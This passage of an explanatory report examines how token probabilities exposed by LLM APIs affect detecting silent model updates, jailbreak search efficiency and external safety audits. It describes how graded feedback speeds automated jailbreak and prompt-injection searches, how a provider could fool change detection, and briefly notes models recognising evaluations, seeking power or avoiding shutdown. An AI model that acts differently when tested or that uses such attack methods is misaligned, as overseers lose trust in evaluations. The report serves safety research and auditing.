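Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which anyone can download but most customers use through a hosting company. Companies that mainly host such models accounted for about three-quarters of the monitoring time, and the changes may reflect how they run their servers, so the count doesn't show that open models are less stable. The other three changes affected closed models and included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

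The researchers detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which shows that there was no large, sudden shift. But they could easily have missed a small update, or a large one that the provider introduced gradually, because they had no confirmed changes to check against and used a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical listed token became about 2.7 times more or less likely.

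The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. No provider confirmed what had happened, so the study cannot show how many of the 37 shifts came from new training.

A provider could also defeat the method by recognising the test prompt, the letter "x", and returning saved logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if customers found out. Other prompts work about as well, so an outsider can also keep a secret set of them.

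### Detecting changes from text alone

Many endpoints return no logprobs, so researchers have also looked for changes in the text itself. Model equality testing starts from the fact that two responses from the same model tend to share more tokens than two from different models. It counts the positions at which two responses have the same token and combines three averages:

difference = agreement within old + agreement within new − 2 × agreement between old and new

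Suppose two old responses agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, two new ones also agree at 20, and an old and a new one agree at 18. The difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 18 = 4. It would be close to 0 if the model had not changed. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this test detected quantised versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which was the false-alarm rate they had allowed. It did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but failed when only a fifth of the responses came from the quantised version.

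Text reveals much more if the outsider chooses the right prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. They call these border inputs, and their method B3IT. If the logits of the two tokens differ by a gap *g*, and no other token comes close, the probability of the leading token is:

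p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

At a temperature of 1, an update that widens the logit gap between the top two tokens from 0 to 0.05 raises the leading token's probability from 50% to 51%, and an outsider would need thousands of responses to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update raises it from 50% to 99%, and a handful of responses is enough. But for an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the leading token's probability at this lower temperature is practically 100% both before and after the update. A low temperature therefore helps an outsider detect small updates only on prompts where the top two tokens are nearly tied.

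Logits can tie exactly because models round them, and noise between requests can tip a near tie either way. To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. They then collect 50 responses to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs only three responses per prompt. If a prompt that used to get two different answers now always gets the same one, the model has probably changed.

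On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Its AUROC was still 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. The best version of model equality testing cost $67 a year to come close to B3IT's overall accuracy. Logprob tracking remains cheaper and slightly more accurate where logprobs are available.

The researchers found at least one border input on about three-quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. An earlier search found border inputs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Anthropic served it, but none when Amazon did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, and Anthropic does not offer logprobs. Outsiders can therefore notice small changes to some models, including closed ones, without logprobs.

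They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog independently confirmed one of these, recording that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model on 29 January. This shows that B3IT can detect real changes, but replacing a model is a much larger change than a typical round of fine-tuning.

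### From "changed" to "safety training changed"

None of these methods identifies what caused a change in a model. Chauvin and colleagues say so about logprob tracking, and argue that customers should know about any change that affects outputs. Someone studying safety training, however, needs to know whether that training caused the change, since many other things could have caused it.

Differences in hardware and software are among the most ordinary causes of changes in logprobs. Cai and colleagues ran the same copy of Llama-3-8B on two types of processor with different versions of the same software, and the logprobs differed within the first 20 tokens. Quantisation also changes them. The way an interface displays tokens can matter too. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the listed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change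 in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

Providers also alter prompts and routing. Three times in 2025, someone deployed a modified system prompt to the version of Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. That year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic also degraded responses from its Claude models for weeks, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outsider might have mistaken any of these for new training.

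It is easier to rule out that a model has been replaced by another, because some tests are designed to be insensitive to small changes. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts to which a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong. Other models often give different answers, while changing the system prompt or temperature has little effect. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the test detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In the researchers' audit of resellers, 7 of 28 endpoints did not match the advertised model.

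An outsider could record such answers before a suspected change and repeat the questions afterwards. If logprob tracking detects a change but the factual answers stay the same, the provider has probably modified the model or its setup rather than replaced it. This second step is cheap, since one audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a suspicious model was derived from a known source model. The tester collects responses from the suspicious model and calculates how probable each token is according to the source model and several unrelated ones. The resulting pattern is meant to survive fine-tuning, quantisation and new system prompts. Depending on the source model, the test separated derived models from unrelated ones with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00. It requires the source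 model's weights, so an outsider could use it to show that a closed service runs a modified open model, but not to compare two versions of a closed model.

Once outsiders have ruled out a replacement model, they can use the image to exclude some of the remaining explanations. A new system prompt cannot change the image, so a changed image points to new weights or quantisation. An unchanged image is less informative because it is consistent with a new prompt, new hardware, or any training that left the output matrix unchanged, such as an attention-only update.

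Even proof of new training would not reveal its purpose. A single training step can produce a detectable shift on "x" without noticeably affecting behaviour, so the size of the shift does not help. A change in refusals also does not prove that the developer intended it. Chauvin and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning in one domain affects responses in others, so training on code might accidentally change which requests the model refuses.

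### Comparing neutral and refusal-prone prompts

An outsider could narrow down the cause by tracking two sets of prompts, one with neutral requests and one with requests near the refusal boundary. This suggestion follows from the evidence above but has not been tested.

New hardware or quantisation should change the logprobs on both sets. Training aimed at refusals should change them more on the refusal-prone set, at least for methods like the one in *SAVeR$^2$*, which had little effect on general prompts. The outsider would calculate *S* for both sets and compare each result with that set's usual variation, because some prompts are less stable than others.

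*S* treats rises and falls alike, so the direction of the change would provide further evidence. For each refusal-prone prompt, the outsider could check whether the log-odds of a refusal opening had gone up or down. A change unrelated to refusals might raise them on about half of the prompts. If so, they would rise on 15 or more of 20 prompts by chance about 2% of the time.

That figure assumes the refusal scores move independently across prompts, and they may not. Many refusals start with the same token, whose logit always depends on the same row of the output matrix. Rounding that row could shift the refusal score in the same direction on many similar prompts. Harmless requests with similar wording would be a useful control, since rounding should affect them in much the same way.

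Where an interface returns no logprobs, border inputs could serve the same purpose. The outsider would look for requests that the model is about equally likely to begin refusing or begin answering, then record which opening is more likely after a change. Almost any update would upset this balance, but one that made the model more cautious should make refusal more likely for most of the requests. Such requests might be hard to find, because B3IT's search used random single tokens, not requests that a model might refuse.

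Researchers could test these ideas on open models by adding new variants to TinyChange, some trained only on refusals and others either trained only on code or quantised. The comparison would be useful if it distinguished these two groups. It still wouldn't distinguish new safety training from a new system prompt instructing the model to refuse more often, since both would selectively raise the probability of refusing. To distinguish those, an outsider would need to recover the hidden prompt, as Nazir and colleagues did for some prompts on an open model, or get the provider to disclose it.

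## Do exposed probabilities make refusals easier to defeat?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. People find some jailbreaks by hand and others with programs that try many variations. The concern about exposed probabilities mainly involves these programs. A visible refusal shows only that an attempt failed, but a probability may also show whether the attempt came closer to working than the previous one.

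### Why graded feedback speeds up a search

A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million possible combinations. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a person who tries every combination in turn needs about 500,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the person needs only about 33, because they can set one dial at a time and the possibilities for each dial add up instead of multiplying.

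When a model almost always refuses, someone who sees only its text can't easily tell whether a new prompt has come closer to working. Logprobs can provide that feedback, because they show changes in the chance of a refusal that are too small to notice in the responses.

The probability of a response's opening words can mislead a search, because it can change without the rest of the response changing. A search that uses only text also gets some graded feedback, since one response may refuse outright while another offers partial help.

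Researchers have measured the benefit of graded feedback for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) altered pictures slightly to make one classifier give a chosen wrong label. They varied how much of its output the search could see:

| Output the search could see | Success rate | Median queries |
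|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Adding a single probability to the label reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 54. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price that Ilyas and colleagues cite for a commercial image service, the median attack would cost about $28 with all the probabilities and $6,480 with labels alone. Both kinds of search now take fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best methods need dozens of queries with scores, while methods that use only labels need thousands.

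These ratios may not hold for language models. A program can change a picture in tiny steps, but it can change text only by whole tokens. The classifier also gives the probability of the very label the attacker wants, while a language model's first-token probability is only a clue to whether a useful answer will follow.

### Success rates with and without logprobs

Early results on language models show that attackers could succeed with or without logprobs. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested the same 50 harmful requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which exposed logprobs, and on six Claude models, which returned only text. The success rate was 100% on all eight models, as judged by GPT-4, although GPT-4 produced several false positives on Claude 2.1.

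The researchers adapted their approach to each model, so these rates do not show how much logprobs helped. They defeated GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals without using its logprobs. For five of the Claude models, they used a different interface feature that made a search unnecessary. For the sixth, they reused material that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, which exposed logprobs. One provider's exposed probabilities may therefore help people attack another provider's model.

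Andriushchenko and colleagues note that two earlier attacks relied on logit bias and stopped working when OpenAI prevented it from affecting the returned logprobs. But their own search succeeded on GPT-4o using the logprobs that were still available.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, come closer to a direct comparison. They reran the earlier logprob-guided method on four models and compared it with their own search, which uses only text:

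| Model | Before search | With logprobs | Text alone | Average queries, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | No logprobs | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | No logprobs | 40% | 79.3 |

Where both methods reached 100%, the success rates cannot show which was more efficient, and the researchers report average queries only for the text method. That method averaged about six queries on GPT-4 Turbo without logprobs, so using them could save at most about five. However, the search started from material that earlier researchers had already refined, and the query count leaves out that work.

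On GPT-4.1 mini, the logprob method did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its goal may have triggered the model's defences. If so, the result reflects a difference between the two goals and doesn't show that logprobs are unhelpful.

They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 76.8% of the time with logprobs and 75.0% with text alone. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 85.7% with logprobs and 87.5% with text alone. Each of these gaps is one case out of 56. The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-70B, where attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time with logprobs and 75.0% with text alone. These results are further evidence that text can provide enough feedback for a search, but prompt injection depends less on getting past refusals than jailbreaking does.

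The text method can also fail completely, as it did in the jailbreak tests when GPT-4o mini refused to provide the feedback that the search needed. Zhang and colleagues propose training models to refuse such requests more often. This training would not stop an interface from returning logprobs, which accompany refusals as well as answers. Logprobs could become more useful to attackers as models learn to withhold feedback in text.

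*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack using exposed logprobs succeeded more often than a different method. On one set of requests, its success rate was 75.2% compared with 52.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 18.7% compared with 10.2% on GPT-4o, but both models are old.

### The missing controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of logprobs, researchers would need to attack the same model with the same method, goal, requests and query budget, changing only whether the search has access to logprobs. No published study appears to have done this for a language model's refusals.

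Almost any jailbreak method looks good if it has unlimited attempts, so the query budget matters. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for comparing methods at equal numbers of calls to the target model. Providers limit these calls, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or suspension. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a similar idea to defence. In one test, a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it never gives unsafe help in those attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting unsafe help, the model would pass about 90% of the time at ten attempts but only 37% at 100.

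Comparing final success rates could miss the effect of exposing logprobs. Suppose a search takes 200 queries with logprobs and 5,000 without. Given unlimited queries, both versions succeed. If the provider suspends the account after 1,000 suspicious queries, only the version with logprobs succeeds. If the limit is 50, both fail. Hiding logprobs would change the outcome only when the limit falls between 200 and 5,000 queries.

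Successful attacks on models that don't expose logprobs show that hiding logprobs is not enough to protect a model, though hiding them may still have made those attacks slower or more expensive.

The two versions of the search could not be identical, because a search without logprobs needs another way to choose between attempts. Ilyas and colleagues faced this problem with image classifiers and built a substitute for the missing probabilities. A fair test on language models would use the best text-based substitute available, because a real attacker would too. Researchers could run the test on open models and hide the logprobs from one version of the search. They could also compare lists of 5 and 20 tokens to see whether a shorter list slows the search.

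### What other safeguards change

An attacker who uses logprobs to overcome a model's trained refusals may still be blocked by a separate classifier.

Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the next generation over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many different requests. These results show that classifiers can stop many attacks that get past a model's refusals. Because Anthropic does not offer logprobs, the tests did not measure how much they would have helped attackers.

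According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic similarly responded to a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 by saying that getting past the model's refusals does not disable its separate safeguards. The company also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

However, classifiers may not be completely separate from the logprobs. Anthropic and OpenAI both use some classifiers that read the model's internal activity, which also produces the logprobs. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that even a short list of logits retains some information about that activity, so logprobs might weakly reflect such a classifier's decision. Nobody appears to have tested this.

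Account monitoring can limit a search that makes many queries. OpenAI says it reviews accounts whose activity reaches certain risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them. It also applies a stricter refusal boundary to cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. An attacker whose account had moved to the stricter boundary could no longer rely on measurements made before the change.

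When a provider monitors queries, each one adds to an attacker's risk of detection, so searches that need fewer queries become more useful. The UK AI Security Institute developed an automated attack on classifiers and concluded that defences that examine one interaction at a time are not enough. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Hiding logprobs could complement this monitoring by forcing attackers to make more queries, unless the model's text already gives them enough feedback.

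Hidden reasoning can make the logprobs of the visible answer less useful to an attacker, because the model may already have decided whether to refuse. Seeing the reasoning would help an attacker more. OpenAI gave its internal testers access to GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning and safeguard policies, and says this made jailbreaks easier to find than seeing responses alone. It also told outside testers when different safeguards had blocked an attempt, which let them look for weaknesses more systematically. This is evidence that richer feedback helps people search for jailbreaks, but OpenAI does not measure the benefit, and the feedback was not logprobs. Even with the extra feedback, the four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

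### A real saving or a minor factor?

One reading of the evidence is that logprobs make attacks meaningfully easier. Graded feedback greatly reduced the number of queries needed to fool image classifiers, and OpenAI's testers benefited from seeing more than the model's responses. If logprobs helped one person find and publish a jailbreak, others could then use it without logprobs. Anthropic's draft framework for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks treats a technique as more severe if it is easy to discover, and techniques that are already public get the highest discoverability score.

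Alternatively, logprobs may matter little compared with a model's other weaknesses. Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had jailbroken every frontier model it tested. For some models, the time this took rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies attributes to investment in safeguards. The text-based search by Zhang and colleagues also needed at most a few dozen queries on most of the models they tested. Hiding an open model's logprobs in a commercial interface offers almost no protection, because anyone can download the weights and calculate every probability.

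The second reading better fits the older closed models in these experiments, since text alone was often enough to defeat their refusals quickly. It may fit newer models less well. The text search succeeded on only 40% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and took far more queries than on the other models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As text-only searches become harder, logprobs can save an attacker more effort. The saving would probably be largest on a service that relies mainly on a strongly trained model's own refusals, returns logprobs for the tokens that determine whether the model refuses, and limits how many attempts a customer can make.

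## What does access to probabilities add to an external audit?

In an external audit, people outside a company evaluate its model. Auditors want to prevent harm, but they need some of the same information as an attacker, such as how likely a model is to do something it has not yet done. Token probabilities can help them judge how close a model is to giving a different answer, how often a rare harmful answer would occur across many users, and whether customers still get the version that the auditors tested.

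### How close a model is to a different answer

Auditors who cannot see probabilities usually repeat a request and count the results. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, read the approval probabilities of nine open models from their logprobs and estimated those of two hosted models from five responses per request.

Five responses to a request allow only six estimates of how often the model approves it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If a model would approve a request 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that all five responses are refusals and the auditor records 0. Averaging over 40 requests with five responses each gives finer steps of 0.005. Repeated sampling is therefore adequate for comparing average behaviour, but poor at finding individual requests on which a model has a small chance of answering differently.

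Some audits need more than a short list of logprobs. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how untrusted text affects a model's choice of action. On open models, they chose a target action and added up the log-odds of each of its tokens, whether or not the model would have written them. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they instead used a forced choice between options, which separated high from low scores only on GPT-4o mini.

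### Forecasting answers too rare to observe

A harmful answer can be too rare to appear in an audit but still occur regularly in use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. On average, it gives one harmful answer a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers even lower probabilities, down to one in a billion. At that level, an auditor would need about 3 billion attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

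Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test instead. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high the maximum will rise as the number of queries grows. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

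score = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least as high as a given score, and *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries comes from setting *n* to 100,000, solving for the score and converting it back to a probability.

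If elicitation probabilities are written as powers of ten, the straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 queries and finds that the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking at that rate. For simplicity, this example uses two points instead of ten:

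| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 0.017 |

An auditor who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful. Yet the worst of 100,000 similar queries is forecast to produce a harmful response about once in 60 attempts.

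Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer too confident. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

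### Why the forecasts used logprobs

Jones and colleagues wrote one harmful sentence per substance and calculated its probability as a response to each query. This takes little compute, because the model processes the query and sentence only once, but it doesn't count any other wording of the same instructions. A variation measures the probability of one revealing keyword after the words that lead up to it, which requires an interface that lets the user supply the start of a response.

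The researchers also tried the more realistic measure of sampling responses and checking them for the keyword. They drew at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, or a million in total. The forecasts remained useful, correctly predicting 75% of the time when the highest probability would exceed 0.5. Logprobs therefore reduce the number of samples this kind of forecast needs, but an auditor who can draw enough samples can manage without them.

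Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which does not give customers logprobs for its Claude models. Even a customer with a top-20 list could not usually repeat the main experiment, because the list would omit many tokens of a sentence that the model is unlikely to write. Another of their experiments should be easier to reproduce because it used multiple-choice questions, and a top-20 list would normally include both answer options. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about, for example, seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the system prompt. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 0.05.

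All these forecasts depend on future queries resembling the tested ones. That would no longer hold if attackers adapted to the model's responses, and it might not hold if ordinary users found new uses for the model. The researchers checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the original test, so extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

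### Estimating rare answers from weights

Auditors who have a model's weights can estimate the probability of a harmful answer without choosing the answer's wording in advance. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

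To avoid drawing so many samples, they altered each model's internal activity so that it refused less often, and sampled from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, a technique called importance sampling:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ p(original) / p(unsafe), where the sum runs over the harmful answers among *k* samples

Suppose 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely in the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 0.0001. At that rate, an auditor who drew 500 answers directly from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

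The researchers needed the weights to create the unsafe version, but the weighting requires only the logprobs of complete answers. They suggest that future methods might work with output logits and the ability to supply the start of a response. They also mention fine-tuning as a way to create an unsafe version. An auditor with fine-tuning access might therefore be able to use importance sampling without holding the weights, if the provider also returned the logprobs of text that the auditor supplied. Those logprobs would be more useful for an audit than a longer list of likely tokens.

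A precise estimate for one request can still be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. For one request, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but for the most dangerous rewording it was 1.5 in a thousand.

### What auditors can learn from text alone

Some methods estimate rare behaviour from responses alone, without token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, one prompt in ten might produce a fairly long response, one in ten of those a very long response, and one in ten of those an extreme one. The probability of an extreme response is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest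 responses. Using as few as 200 responses, the researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote excessively long responses.

Length works well for this because it shows how close each response came to the extreme. Most refusals look alike, so a text-only search has little to guide it towards the rare prompt that gets an answer. The log-odds of a refusal opening could show how close each prompt came to getting an answer, but Eshra and colleagues did not test this. They also generated their prompts artificially and warn that the probabilities do not show how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

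In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) test a new model on real conversations instead of artificial prompts. They remove the last response from past conversations and have the new model write another. A grading model then counts misbehaviour in 20 categories. When a category's rate later changed by at least half, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but it predicted only 1.7 cases of a misbehaviour called calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, when the real rate was 35.2.

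Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that the public collection WildChat gave weaker but still informative predictions. For behaviours that occur at least a few times per 100,000 responses, this may be a better use of an auditor's budget than logprobs, because it measures what the model writes in realistic situations. Logprobs become more valuable for rarer behaviours.

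### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number can rule out failures elsewhere. The results also depend on which inputs the auditors think to try, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

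Their example is a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. With text alone, auditors can only compare responses to users who say they are conservative or liberal. With access to the model's internal activity, they can test whether a classifier can distinguish the two groups. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat them differently. Logprobs would fall between these approaches because they could reveal a small difference that does not appear in the responses, but only for the prompts the auditors tried.

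This table combines Casper and colleagues' comparison with the later work on rare answers:

| Access | What it adds | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Standard tests, handmade attacks and searches based on responses | How likely an unseen response is |
| Logprobs | Attacks guided by probabilities, and cheaper estimates of rare answers | Whether the model has harmful abilities that it rarely shows |
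| Fine-tuning | Searches for abilities that safety training has suppressed | Which internal processes cause a refusal |
| Weights | More efficient attacks, and direct study of the model's internal activity | Why the developer trained the model as it did |

Casper and colleagues list only one technique that sampling probabilities add, which is guiding attacks. This undervalues the probabilities because it leaves out forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. But the later work also supports Casper and colleagues' main argument, since the most flexible method for estimating rare answers used the model's weights.

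When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Full access lets auditors investigate more questions, but it does not guarantee that they can answer them. The researchers acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are imperfect and that thorough analysis is hard to scale up.

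### What probabilities cannot show

Token probabilities give only indirect evidence about training data, and auditors may not need them to test whether a model has seen a particular collection of text. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, have a model predict the next token of a document with and without related text before it. The extra text tends to improve predictions on unfamiliar documents and worsen them on memorised ones. On 11 open models, this method separated seen from unseen collections with an AUROC of 0.952. The best method that used token probabilities scored 0.961, and three others scored between 0.585 and 0.759. The researchers describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory.

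Logprobs are more useful for estimating how easily someone could make a model reproduce a protected passage. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) estimates the number of queries this would take from how highly the model ranks each token of the passage. Both kinds of test require text the auditor already has. Neither could reveal the examples a developer used to teach refusals, so the auditor would need the developer's records to see them.

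Probabilities don't explain why a model refuses. It might have learned to avoid the harm, or it might have recognised a test and behaved more cautiously than usual. Either could produce the same probabilities. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated. Auditors can reduce this problem by using realistic prompts, but not by measuring the response to an unrealistic prompt more precisely.

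Finally, each list covers only the next token, given the text so far. In a long task, a model may take hundreds of steps and react to files, websites and other programs. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 200 steps would be 18%. But real steps depend on one another, so an auditor cannot calculate the risk of the whole task from the first few logprobs. Estimating that risk requires running the task or a realistic simulation of it.

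### Who gets access

Anyone can use public logprobs without the provider's permission, so independent researchers can repeat one another's measurements and publish results that the provider dislikes. But attackers and competitors get the same numbers.

A provider could instead give vetted researchers a separate interface. Casper and colleagues describe one that lets auditors run their own analyses on a model without being able to copy its weights. In another proposal, auditors develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues note that it is still hard to make an interface both flexible and secure, because some combinations of outputs would let a user reconstruct the weights. For the most sensitive work, they suggest that auditors visit the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

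Contracted evaluators can see material that a company would not publish. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an unredacted version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and monitoring. Anthropic shared some of this evidence with METR. Confidential access can therefore make an audit better informed but harder for others to check.

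Regulators may not need to rely on a company's goodwill. The European Commission's powers to request information and access to models were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading AI companies.

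### What the EU code promises evaluators

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires that evaluation teams have adequate access, including "as appropriate" to a model's internal activity, gradients, and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which could help them separate the effects of safety training from the model's underlying abilities.

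The same terms apply to independent external evaluators. Providers must appoint them unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the provider searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. Providers may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

The words "as appropriate" leave the right to logits uncertain. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of the three standards in the code: text-only access for "best practice", grey-box access, which includes logprobs, for "state of the art", and full access for "more innovative" methods. On that reading, a provider could give evaluators only text and still meet one of the standards. They also report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the code, at least 20 business days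 is appropriate for most evaluations.

These provisions cover evaluation teams, not ordinary customers. Under the code, providers should also protect unreleased weights by securing the interfaces that can access them, for instance by limiting the rate of output. The code therefore supports giving evaluators detailed outputs while restricting how much information leaves the company.

### Should providers reserve logprobs for auditors?

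Researchers who extracted architectural details from logprobs drew different conclusions about public access. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) argue that the exposure can be beneficial because it lets customers notice changes and hold providers accountable. Carlini and colleagues recommend measures to prevent extraction. OpenAI asked them to withhold two hidden dimensions, so at least one provider considered such details sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think technical safeguards and confidentiality agreements can probably manage the risk of leaks through evaluators.

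Giving logprobs only to auditors would address much of the security concern. Attackers would lose a source of feedback, and competitors would lose a cheap way to measure a model's architecture. Auditors could also get more than the public does now, such as the logprobs of text they supply, because a contract would limit what they could do with the results. For estimating how often a model would give rare harmful answers before its release, auditor-only access is clearly better than giving the public the logprobs of the top 20 tokens.

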